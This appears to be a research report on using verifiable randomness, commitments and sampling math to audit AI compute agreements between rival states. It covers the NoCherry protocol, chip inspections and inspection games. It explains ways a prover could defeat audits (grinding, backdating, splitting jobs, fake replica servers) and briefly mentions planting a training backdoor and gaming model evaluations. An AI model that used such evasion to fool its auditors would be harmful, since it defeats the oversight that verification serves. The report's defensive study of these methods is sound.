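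Blum's original protocol suggests a way round this, because it lets Alice learn the result while Bob "should have absolutely no idea" until she chooses to prove it. If A has 40 data centres, B could commit to a secret number from 0 to 39 at the start of the month. A then replies openly with a random number of its own, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 40 gives the site. Only B knows the site until its inspectors reach the gate, when B opens its commitment and A can check that they have come to the right place. B can later publish the opening so that third parties can check too.

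B could still skip the visit if it disliked the site, so it should have to reveal its number at the end of the month whether or not it went. With a verifiable random function, B doesn't need to make a new commitment each month. B publishes its public key once, applies the function to a fresh number from A each month, and releases the proof after the visit. A must choose its numbers after B has published the key, or B could search for a key that led to the sites it wanted.

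### Whose beacon would rival states accept?

League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists 24 partner organisations. Eight have a base in the United States and three in China. British, French, German and Portuguese partners would bring the American side to twelve, the threshold in 2023, so China could reasonably object. The United States might worry more about hacking, which doesn't depend on where a node is. The partners are mostly volunteers running a public service, and nobody chose them for their ability to withstand an intelligence agency.

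The two states could instead run their own beacon with the same software. Suppose each operated five nodes, neutral states operated another five, and the threshold was eleven. Either rival and all the neutral states together would hold ten shares, one too few, so neither rival could predict a value without the other's help. Either could halt the beacon by switching off its five nodes, but the other would notice at once and could treat this as a refusal.

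Rivals may not need an outside operator. Each state trusts its own random numbers, and in a direct coin flip the result is random as long as one party is honest. Cankaya and colleagues rely on this for devices that monitor a data centre's network, where the prover and the verifier each supply their own random number generator.

A beacon can still strengthen a direct flip if its value comes last. A and B might commit to their strings at noon, open them at five past, and produce the seed by hashing both strings together with the value that a beacon publishes at ten past. If the beacon is sound, neither side can know the seed when it decides whether to open its string. If one side has secretly learned to predict the beacon, it still can't compute the seed until the other side opens its string, and refusing to open its own at that point would count as a failed check.

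## How is an audit sample drawn so that nobody can choose it?

A can now commit to its 10,000 job records, and A and B have several ways to produce a random number that neither controls. They still need an exact rule for turning that number into 300 record numbers. They must also agree in advance which commitment and which random number will count, because any choice left open until after the draw lets someone steer the sample.

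### Committees and elections

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, fills a committee each year by picking ten people at random from its eligible volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a way to do this that anyone can check. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers, the names of the public lotteries whose future results they will use, and the exact calculation. After the lotteries, they join the winning numbers into one string and hash it together with a counter. If there are 25 volunteers, they divide the hash by 25, and the remainder plus one is the position of the first person selected. They then raise the counter, hash the string again with it, and divide by 24 to choose among the remaining people, repeating this until they have picked all ten.

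Much of Eastlake's advice comes from past problems. Stock prices were a poor source of randomness because trading suspensions and share splits left people unsure which figure to use. The last lottery to report should supply a good part of the randomness, or someone with slight influence over it could work out which result they wanted and push for it. The published list must never change, even if someone on it turns out to be ineligible. The organisers skip that person and draw one more, because deleting the name would shorten the list and could change every selection. A should likewise leave its log unchanged after committing to it, even if it finds a duplicate record, and explain the duplicate if the draw picks it.

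NIST's 2019 draft *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* gives a general version of the method. The organiser writes a statement S that specifies the beacon, the time of the value to use, the list of items, the number to select, the selection program and what to do if the beacon fails. The organiser publishes a hash of S, waits for the beacon value R, and then hashes S and R together to get the seed, Hash(S, R). One of NIST's examples selects 16 voting precincts for a hand count. Someone who published no statement beforehand could try many beacon times and report the most convenient one, so NIST recommends noon (UTC) as the default, if possible on the first of the month.

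According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped prompt the agency's beacon project by pointing out that public randomness could be useful for auditing voting machines. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand and keep going until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, if necessary to a full count. Before the draw, they fix a manifest that lists the containers of ballots and the number in each. They do not need to commit to the contents of each ballot, because paper in a sealed box, unlike A's digital records, is hard to rewrite in the minutes after a draw.

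The law article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) combined cryptographic commitments with fair random choices as a way to oversee automated decisions. As Karamuk and colleagues note, the article also describes the danger that someone might draw repeatedly and keep the result they liked best, and it proposes a beacon as the source of the seed.

### Six seconds from anchor to sample

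Designs for checking AI work often assume that the sample is drawn fairly. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training, assumes that the provider commits first and cannot predict which stretches of training the auditors will examine. NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues whose name refers to cherry-picking, is one way to make that assumption true.

A makes a salted hash of each of the 10,000 records, then signs a document that contains the hashes, the share of records it will open (3 per cent), the beacon it will use and a name for the audit. The document also states the anchor round, the beacon round under way when A signs. The beacon value that determines the sample always comes two rounds after the anchor.

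Suppose the anchor round begins at 12:00:00. The beacon produces a value every three seconds, and the value used to draw the sample will appear two rounds later, at 12:00:06. A signs at 12:00:01 and sends the document to several independent servers at once. Each server checks the signature, records the time and accepts the document only if it arrives before 12:00:05, which leaves a second's margin for clock errors. A then has four seconds to reach every server. In general, it would have between two and five seconds, depending on when in the round it signed.

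At 12:00:06 every server can compute the sample. Following NIST's construction, a program hashes the beacon value together with the hash of A's document. It uses the result as a seed to shuffle the list until it has picked 300 records. There are about 2^1,940 possible samples of 300 from 10,000 records, and a 256-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of them. This does no harm as long as nobody can tell the numbers used in the shuffle from truly random ones, which is a standard assumption about the hash function.

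NoCherry also has a mode in which each record gets its own random-looking number, and A opens the record if that number falls below a threshold. This suits a log that A commits to one record at a time, but the sample size varies. With A's figures, the sample would usually contain between about 265 and 335 records.

Each server signs a receipt that contains A's document, the time it arrived, the beacon value and the list of selected records. A then opens those records. Anyone with the receipts and the opened records can check the signatures, the times and the beacon value, recompute the sample, and compare each record with its hash, all offline.

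Besides sound hashes and signatures, the protocol requires that the number of colluding beacon operators stay below the threshold. At least one of the servers whose receipts B requires must report times honestly and enforce the rule about names described below. A must also have an identity through which B can hold it to account, because A can easily generate new signing keys.

### Late commitments and split rounds

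The servers prevent A from committing after the draw by rejecting late documents. The anchor alone would not prevent this, because at 12:10 A would know which records the 12:00:06 value selects and could write the old anchor number on a new document. Karamuk and colleagues suggest adding an outside timestamping service in case all the required servers collude with A to backdate their receipts.

The anchor keeps honest servers from disagreeing about which beacon value to use. Without it, each server might use the first value after the document arrives. A document sent just before 12:00:03 could reach one server in time for the 12:00:03 value and another in time only for the 12:00:06 value. A would then hold valid receipts for two different samples and could show B whichever it preferred. With an anchor, both servers must use the same round, and a server that receives the document too late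 must reject it.

### Drawing until the sample looks good

A could also grind, which means making many commitments in secret and keeping the one that yields the sample A prefers. Changing a single salt gives A's document a new hash and therefore an unrelated sample, even though the records are the same.

Suppose a log has 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and an audit opens 10 per cent of them. A fair sample contains at least one bad record with probability 0.653, so A escapes with probability 0.35. If A instead registers five versions of the log and shows B only the receipt with the sample most favourable to A, A is caught only if all five samples contain a bad record. The probability of that is 0.653^5, or about 0.12, so A escapes with probability 0.88.

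| Log and audit | Chance of escape, one draw | Chance of escape, five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, 10 bad, 100 opened | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 records, 50 bad, 100 opened | 0.0045 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 records, 100 bad, 300 opened | 0.047 | 0.21 |

The last row shows the running example with a hundred forbidden jobs. Five draws would not make A feel safe, but a hundred would raise its chance of escape to 99 per cent. At the speeds Karamuk and colleagues measured, a laptop could prepare a hundred versions of A's log in about three seconds.

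NoCherry addresses this with the name rule. A name consists of A's public key, the title of a series and a number within it, such as "job log, 12" for December. B fixes the name and the required servers in advance. An honest server registers only one commitment under each name. B demands receipts from all the required servers for the same commitment, so one honest server is enough to limit A to one acceptable version, even if all the others help A cheat. If A sends one version to some honest servers and a second version to others, A cannot get all the receipts for either.

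A learns the sample before B sees any receipt, so it could still abandon a bad draw, blame a server and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, B should ask the servers what they hold. If any server holds a commitment with the agreed name and A's signature, the audit uses that commitment, and A fails unless it produces all the receipts and openings. B allows a new name only if every required server answers and none lists the old one. A dishonest server cannot frame A by inventing a commitment, because it cannot forge A's signature.

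As before, a selected record that A does not open counts as failed, even if there was never a record behind the hash.

None of this protects B if it accepts any name or key A offers. Karamuk and colleagues' planned use is a shared set of video tests for AI, where each institution gets one invited node under one identity. This should be easy for states, because a treaty can list one key for each party.

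Other designs use timing to limit the number of attempts. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get fresh random values from a quantum computer and prove to outsiders that they are fresh. A dishonest client could run the procedure several times in parallel and pick the result it prefers. The verifier therefore uses the first result to appear on a public blockchain after a time it has set. This also leaves only one valid draw, but it needs a public record whose order nobody disputes.

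### Tests with three servers

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor with three servers on a local testbed and the live beacon. In each trial they sent one commitment to all three servers, adding delays that spread the arrivals over as much as three seconds. Without an anchor, the servers used two different beacon rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those the two rounds gave different samples. This never happened when the commitment reached all the servers at the same time, and always happened when the arrivals were three seconds apart.

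The researchers ran 630 trials with an anchor, for a total of 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807 of these, and every accepted submission used the correct round, so no two accepting servers disagreed. The researchers deliberately caused most of the rejections by waiting between one and six seconds before sending the document in 420 of the trials.

The other 210 trials compared two ways of choosing the anchor. When the client asked a public relay for the beacon's latest round, the servers accepted only 70 per cent of submissions, because the relay was often out of date. In 57 of 490 requests, the relay returned a round so old that no server could have accepted it. When the client also worked out the round from its own clock and used the later of the two, acceptance rose to 97 per cent. An audit that needs every receipt needs all three servers to accept, which happened in 39 of 70 trials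 with the relay alone and 126 of 140 with both the relay and the clock.

Signing and checking take as little time as committing. For 100,000 records, a laptop took 85 milliseconds to sign the commitments and 119 milliseconds to check a receipt. Checking the openings of 10,000 selected records took about a third of a second. Hashing the records can take much longer if they are large. At the measured speed of 10 gigabytes in about 25 seconds, hashing a log with a terabyte of inputs and outputs would take around 40 minutes.

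A local testbed cannot reproduce the delays between continents or the drift of independent clocks. The anchor tests also used an earlier version of the file format, though with the same anchor rule, and nobody has put the current version into regular use. The results show that the software follows its rules. The claim that those rules prevent cheating rests on written arguments, which the researchers call sketches rather than proofs.

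### Audits of tests and models

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a related design for AI tests whose owners keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. The owner commits to each question, and an auditor, rather than a public draw, picks some for the owner to open. If fewer than 95 per cent of the questions are sound, the chance that 100 chosen at random all pass is at most about 0.006.

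The owner could also show the auditor a good set of questions and then test models on a bad one. Rajore and colleagues propose that the owner give auditors and developers the same commitment and prove, without revealing the questions, that the test used the committed set. Likewise, A's log might not match what the machines did.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses a public draw to measure how a model behaves, for example how often it gives harmful answers. The parties first fix the model, the scoring rule and a program that generates test questions from random numbers. A later lottery result or beacon value determines the questions. The owner runs the model on all of them once, and any number of auditors can check the claimed result by repeating a small part of the work. Ignoring constant factors, checking a rate to within one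 percentage point takes the owner about 10,000 evaluations and each auditor about 100.

Unlike A's records, the questions are public, so the owner has no private data to sample. Each auditor must still make its own random choices in secret, because an owner that knew which answers would be checked could get those right and lie about the rest. The method also assumes that the model stays the same after the draw. If an agreement allowed only models with a low rate of harmful answers, the owner would first have to commit to the weights, and there would have to be a way to tell whether the answers came from those weights.

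### Job records and site visits

If A only had to convince B, the two could do without most of NoCherry. B would accept one commitment a month directly from A, and they could then flip coins to choose the seed. The servers and receipts become useful when a third state has to decide whether to believe B's accusation.

For that purpose, the agreement could require receipts from three servers, one run by A, one by B and one by a neutral state. B would then know that A could not backdate or grind even if A and the neutral state conspired, because B trusts its own server. But B could also sabotage the audit by having its server ignore A's document. The neutral server could then forward the document, and the agreement could hold B at fault if B's server still did not issue a receipt.

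A monthly audit also does not need to finish in six seconds. A could commit to December's log at noon on 1 January and use the beacon value from one o'clock. That value is just as unpredictable, and the longer wait would prevent most of the failures in the tests. Karamuk and colleagues note that a later round would give documents more time to arrive.

The same procedure can choose which of A's declared data centres B will visit. Before the draw, both sides sign a numbered list of sites and a statement of which beacon value and program they will use. They could number the chips instead of the sites, much as election officials number ballots across many boxes. If the first site has 60,000 chips, the second 30,000 and the third 10,000, drawing chip 74,512 selects the second site. Large sites then get more visits, which makes sense if the worry is a large training run.

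Sites can become unavailable, for example because of a fire. Eastlake recommends drawing more names than necessary, in order, so that replacements are ready. In inspections, A could exploit this by closing a site it did not want B to see. The statement should therefore list the few acceptable reasons for skipping a site and how B can check them. Any other closure would count as a failed visit.

A public draw gives A advance warning, but this may not matter if B is coming to count chips that would take weeks to move. If the visit has to be a surprise, the draw still has to be private.

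## How many checks are enough?

Even a fair draw can miss every violation. The number of records B needs to open depends on how large a violation it wants to catch and how sure it wants to be of catching it.

### The chance of missing everything

Let N be the number of records in the log, k the number that break the agreement, and n the number that B opens. The share of records that break the agreement is p = k/N. Assume for now that B recognises every violation it opens.

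In a very large log, opening a few records hardly changes the mix of those that remain. Each draw misses the bad records with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. B therefore catches at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a smaller log, it matters that B never opens the same record twice. There are C(N, n) = N!/(n!(N − n)!) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(N − k, n) of them contain no bad record. B's chance of catching at least one is then

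1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n).

Suppose A's log has 10,000 records and B opens 300 of them. If 100 records are bad, B's chance of finding at least one is 95.3 per cent by the exact formula and 95.1 per cent by the simpler one. The simpler formula never overstates B's chances, so B can safely use it for planning. If only one record is bad, B has a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the simpler formula with experiments on small neural networks. They divided each training run into segments of 50 steps and re-ran ten segments chosen at random. In the forged runs, the trainer had skipped the last 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the work. The formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of forgeries will pass when 10 per cent of the work is skipped, 3 per cent when 30 per cent is skipped, and 0.1 per cent when half is skipped. In the experiments, 31 to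 49 per cent, 2 to 4 per cent and none passed, respectively, depending on the type of network. The 49 per cent is from one type of network, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed, 21 of them because the random draw missed the forged part. A checker would need to re-run 29 segments to have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a run with 10 per cent forged.

### The rule of three

If B finds nothing wrong, it will want to know how large a violation it could have missed. Suppose the violating share p is just large enough that a random sample of n items has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

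After 300 clean checks, B can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the records are bad. If more than 1 per cent were bad, fewer than 5 in 100 such audits would come out clean. The probability that A has complied also depends on how likely A was to cheat in the first place, so it need not be 95 per cent.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the log. If a fraction p of the records are bad, a random draw hits one with probability p, whether the log holds ten thousand records or ten billion. For their network monitor, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 random challenges would catch at least one with 96 per cent probability, however much traffic passes through.

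| Clean checks | Largest violating share, with 95% confidence | That share of 1 million chips | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | over 99.9% |

The number of checks matters much more than the percentage of the log that B opens. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an attacker alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. A client who checks 1 per cent of the blocks makes only ten checks and catches the attacker about 65 per cent of the time. With a million blocks, checking 1 per cent would mean 10,000 checks, and an attacker who altered a tenth of the blocks would almost certainly be caught.

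Random checks are not a practical way to find very small violations. To be 95 per cent sure of finding a single bad record among 10,000, B would have to open 9,500, which would leave A with little privacy.

The size of the fleet does matter if B is worried about a fixed number of chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the US think tank CNAS, proposes that the US export control agency pick exported chips at random and have their owners mail them in at short notice. To be 90 per cent confident that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips out of a million, or 1 per cent, the agency would need to inspect ln(1 − 0.9)/ln(1 − 0.01), or 229 chips. If there were 10 million chips, the same 10,000 would be only 0.1 per cent, and the agency would need to inspect about 2,300. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million,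 for which the formula gives about 4,650 inspections, still fewer than one chip in 4,000.

The idea is still a proposal. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. They expect little disruption, since one US computing centre already replaces about 0.45 per cent of its AI chips each year because of faults.

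### How much computing would a violation need?

To choose n, B has to decide what share of A's computing would be dangerous if misused. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposed agreements, which would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. The figures below assume that A has a million of these chips and wants to finish a forbidden run in 30 days.

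| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 30 days | Share of A's chips | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 0.039% | 7,800 |
| 10^25 | 3,900 | 0.39% | 780 |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 39% | 7 |

These figures assume that the chips work at full speed. Real training is less efficient, so it would need more chips and be easier to catch. Newer chips make training harder to catch, since a chip three times as fast cuts the number needed to a third.

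A covert deployment has no such minimum size. Serving millions of users would take thousands of chips, but one server with eight chips can run many capable models. Eight chips in a million is 0.0008 per cent, and catching them reliably would take about 375,000 checks. How much covert use would matter is unsettled. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes this question for readers, covering both deployment and training.

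The number of checks needed also depends on how long the activity lasts. If 0.1 per cent of A's records are bad every month and B opens 300 a month, B has a 26 per cent chance of catching A in any one month and a 97 per cent chance within a year. That may be good enough for a continuing deployment, but a training run might be over in a month or two, and the model would still exist if B caught A later. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to stop a run before it reaches the limit should set its detection threshold at a fraction of the limit and inspect chips continually.

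### Shavit's calculation for chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random times, included an early estimate of how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Let H be the number of operations in the forbidden run, a the number one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days, and C the number of chips the prover owns. The run needs H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). A chip that took part is evidence only if it saved at least one hash during the run. If chips save f hashes a day on average, the probability of that is 1 − e^(−fT). Inspecting n chips after the run therefore exposes it with probability

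1 − (1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)))^n.

Shavit assumed one hash every ten days on average and aimed for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. To catch a run the size of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model trained with 2.56 × 10^24 operations, a prover with 100,000 H100s would have to submit about 3,000 chips a year for inspection. A prover with 10 million chips would have to submit about 300,000 a year, but only about 6,000 if the run were fifty times larger.

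Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system aimed at runs of 10^25 operations. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the system would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The stock of 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report would roughly double the work.

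The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Hashes from the part of a run below the limit do not prove a violation, because the rules would have allowed a run that stopped there.

A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With half as many chips, the run takes twice as long, and the inspectors get twice as many monthly chances to find one of the chips. Shavit found that making the run even a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help either, because the run produces the same number of hashes on average and spreads them over more chips.

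### One large job or a hundred small ones

Unlike chips, job records can differ greatly in how much computing they cover, so a cheater can pack a forbidden run into fewer, larger jobs to give B fewer chances of finding it. Suppose the run takes up 1 per cent of A's computing for the month. If A logs it as 100 jobs, B has a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one. The chance falls to 26 per cent if A packs the same work into ten jobs, and to 3 per cent if A runs it all as one.

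B can remove this advantage by drawing chip-hours instead of records. A's log would list how many chips each job used and for how many hours. B would number all the chip-hours in the month, draw 300 of them, and open the jobs they belong to. A run that used 1 per cent of the month's computing would have a 1 per cent chance of being picked at each draw, however A divided it, so B would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. A could still understate a job's size, so B would also need a way to check the hours. A simpler option is to open every job above a certain size and sample the rest, as financial auditors often do with transactions.

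Neither method helps with violations that use little computing but do a lot of harm. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a trainer who tampers with one segment of a training run to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In their experiments, ten random checks would find that segment only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

### Checks that miss violations

These figures hold only if B recognises every violation it opens. If B recognises a violation with probability s, each check exposes A with probability ps. B's chance of catching A in n checks is then 1 − (1 − ps)^n, and the upper bound on p after n clean checks is 3/(ns). When s is one half, 300 checks catch a 1 per cent violation 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. B needs 600 checks to get back to 95 per cent, or 3,000 if s is one tenth.

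In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one forged run passed even though the random draw picked the segment in which the forger had stopped training early, after 35 of its 50 steps. The re-run ended some way from the claimed result, but the difference fell within the verifier's tolerance, which was wide because re-runs of honest training do not match exactly either.

Multiplying p by s works if checks miss violations at random, but a determined cheater will look for a forgery that passes every time. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas that had matching serial-number stickers. An inspector who only reads stickers has an s of zero against such replicas, however many stickers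 they read. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking the labels for signs of tampering, which would raise s.

### False alarms

A check can also fail an honest record. If B runs 3,000 checks a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails by mistake, B will see about one false alarm every three days. According to the working draft, a full system would screen millions of workloads a day. At that error rate, each million would produce 100 false alarms. The draft warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

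False alarms also make the rule of three harder to use, because it requires a sample with no alarms. At 3,000 checks a day, an honest A would average nine false alarms every 30 days, and only about one month in 8,000 would have none. B would have to compare the number of alarms with the number it would expect if A were honest. If 0.1 per cent of the records were bad and B recognised all of them, it would see about 99 alarms instead of nine, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If 0.01 per cent were bad, it would see about 18. An honest A would have that many or more in fewer than 1 per cent of months, so B would have reason to be suspicious, but any single alarm would be as likely to be false as real.

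This comparison requires knowing the normal rate of false alarms. The two sides would probably measure it in trials before the agreement took effect. A prover that planned to cheat would want the measured rate to be high, because real violations could then pass as false alarms.

Repeating a failed check removes most false alarms if the faults are random. Two independent errors on the same record would happen once in 100 million checks, or about once in 90 years at 3,000 checks a day. Repetition does not help if the software wrongly flags an unusual but permitted job, because a repeat check will flag it again. The parties would then have to investigate the cause.

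B could also make its checks more lenient, but it would then miss more violations. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this balance was hardest to strike for image-recognition networks, whose training does not repeat exactly even on the same chips. The verifiers set their tolerances by re-running parts of their own training, and the loosest tolerance was about 17 times as wide as the strictest. Even so, 3 per cent of the honest runs of that type failed the check, and the partly forged segment that passed also came from a network of that type.

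## How do random checks and shared lotteries change what rivals do?

A high chance of catching a violation deters A only if getting caught would cost it enough. Let G be what A gains by cheating without B noticing, and R what A loses if B catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If B catches cheating with probability p, cheating brings A an average of (1 − p)G − pR. This is no better than complying when

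p ≥ G/(G + R).

| B's chance of catching A | Loss needed to deter A |
|---|---|
| 3% | 32 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 50% | equal to the gain |
| 95% | about a twentieth of the gain |

In the audit of A's job records, B had a 3 per cent chance of finding a single forbidden job and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of a hundred. If every forbidden job is worth the same to A, the loss A faces if caught must be worth 32 jobs to deter it from running one, but only about five to deter it from running a hundred.

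### The inspection game

So far p has been a fixed number, but B also has a choice, because inspecting takes money and effort. Game theorists have studied this situation since they began working on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats it as an extension of a statistical test. A decides what there is to find and can take B's inspection plan into account, whereas the data in an ordinary test do not depend on how the tester plans to sample them.

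Suppose B decides each month whether to inspect a site, and A decides whether to cheat there, without either seeing the other's choice. An inspection costs B an amount K and always reveals cheating. A violation does B damage D if B misses it and a smaller amount F if B catches it. F is above zero because B would rather the agreement had held. Even after the cost of inspecting, B prefers catching a violation to missing it, so K + F is less than D.

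| | A complies | A cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **B inspects** | A gets 0, B gets −K | A gets −R, B gets −K − F |
| **B does not inspect** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets G, B gets −D |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If B always inspects, A complies, and B would rather stop spending resources on inspections that find no violations. If B stops, A cheats, and B wants to inspect again.

In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides act at random. B inspects with probability G/(G + R), just often enough that A gains nothing by cheating. A cheats with probability q, just often enough that B does equally well whether or not it inspects. B loses an average of K + qF if it inspects and qD if it doesn't, so q = K/(D − F).

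With G = 1, R = 9, K = 1, F = 5 and D = 25, B inspects in 10 per cent of months and A cheats in 5 per cent. B loses 1.25 a month on average.

A heavier penalty does not make A cheat less in this game. If R doubles to 18, B can cut its inspections to about 5 per cent of months, but A still cheats in 5 per cent because its cheating rate, q, depends only on B's costs. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating, from 5 per cent of months to 0.5 per cent if K falls from 1 to 0.1.

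### Announcing the odds

B can do much better by telling A how often it will inspect. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, pointed out that an inspector can publish its inspection rate, but the other side can hardly announce how often it will cheat, because it has promised to comply. Game theorists call the inspector's advantage leadership.

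Suppose B announces an inspection rate slightly above 10 per cent and A believes it. Cheating now loses A money on average, so A complies every month. B inspects about one month in ten, which costs it an average of 0.1 a month instead of 1.25. A is no worse off, since it also averaged zero in the original game. Von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the inspector gains from leadership whenever, at that inspection rate, it would prefer the other side to comply.

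B loses much more by announcing too low a rate than by announcing too high a one. At 9 per cent, A would gain by cheating every month, and B's average loss would be about 23. B can only estimate G and R, so it should announce a higher rate than its estimates require. At 20 per cent, B would lose only 0.2 a month, and A would still be deterred even if its gain from cheating were more than twice B's estimate.

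The difficulty is getting A to believe the announcement. If A complies, B's inspections never find anything, and B could save money by secretly skipping them. A could not easily tell from experience, because even if B keeps its word and inspects at a rate of 10 per cent, there is a 28 per cent chance of a whole year without a visit.

Verifiable randomness solves this. Von Stengel describes Maschler's inspector as using a "roulette wheel" to decide whether to inspect in each period, with a probability others can verify. An agreement could have B inspect whenever the month's random number, between 0 and 1, falls below 0.1. To keep visits a surprise, B would make the draw in private, as described earlier, and publish the proof at the end of each month. A could then check that B inspected when, and only when, the draw required it.

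The draw cannot show how thoroughly B looked on arrival. Inspections can also raise false alarms, but Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector still leads the other side to comply by announcing its procedure in advance.

### A fixed number of inspections

An agreement might give B a fixed number of inspections instead of an inspection rate. Dresher (1962) analysed this case for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector can examine only some of the events of interest, which might be items coming off an assembly line or seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests.

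In the smallest interesting version, B has one inspection to use over two months, and A can cheat at most once. A knows whether B has used its inspection. B gets 1 if it catches A, −1 if A cheats successfully, and 0 if A never cheats. A gets the opposite. The choices in the first month lead to these payoffs for B:

| | A complies in month one | A cheats in month one |
|---|---|---|
| **B inspects in month one** | −1 | 1 |
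| **B waits** | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because B has no inspection left for the second month, so A cheats then without risk. If B waits and A complies, B still has its inspection in the second month, and A complies again.

B inspects in the first month with probability p. B's average payoff is −p if A complies and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if A cheats. B chooses p to make these equal, which gives p = 1/3 and an average payoff of −1/3. By the same calculation, A cheats in the first month with probability 1/3. Overall, A cheats successfully with probability 4/9, B catches it with probability 1/9, and A never cheats with probability 4/9.

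If B has one inspection to use over three months, it inspects in the first month with probability 1/4 and still has the inspection for the last month with probability 1/2.

In this version, B gains nothing by announcing its inspection rates, because whatever one side wins the other loses. Announcing helps if a caught violation is bad for B too, as it was in the first game. But von Stengel shows that, because the number of inspections is fixed, A then complies while B has inspections left and cheats once they run out. In the two-month game, B uses its inspection in the first month a third of the time, and A can then cheat safely in the second.

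Setting a rate of inspection instead of a fixed number closes the gap. Here A's gain and loss are equal, so a 50 per cent chance of inspection each month is enough to remove any expected gain from cheating. If a verifiable coin toss decided each month separately, B would still make one inspection on average over the two months, but A would never know that it was safe to cheat. B would, however, have to be ready to inspect twice. Von Stengel suggests a similar treaty that sets an overall frequency of inspections and uses a public randomisation device.

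Von Stengel also lets A cheat several times, with a different reward each time. For example, A might divert nuclear material in small amounts, with the largest reward for the amount that completes a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to what A would have gained from it, B's best inspection rate depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so B does not need to know how many violations A has planned or already got away with.

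If B has to watch more than one place, it must also decide how to divide its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study motivated by the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, considers an inspector watching two parties. The inspector should spread its effort evenly if each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, but should pick one party at random and concentrate on it if each extra unit adds more.

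Opening records is a case of the first kind. If 1 per cent of the records at each of two data centres are bad, 150 checks at each give B a 78 per cent chance of finding a bad record at any given centre. Making all 300 checks at one centre, chosen at random, would lower that chance to 48 per cent. A physical search might be different if half a team could not search half a building well enough to find anything.

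### Adversaries that fear exposure

Cryptographers developed a similar idea. They had usually designed protocols to protect against either semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, or malicious parties, which may do anything. Protocols that protected against malicious parties were often too slow to be practical. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats who could not risk the embarrassment.

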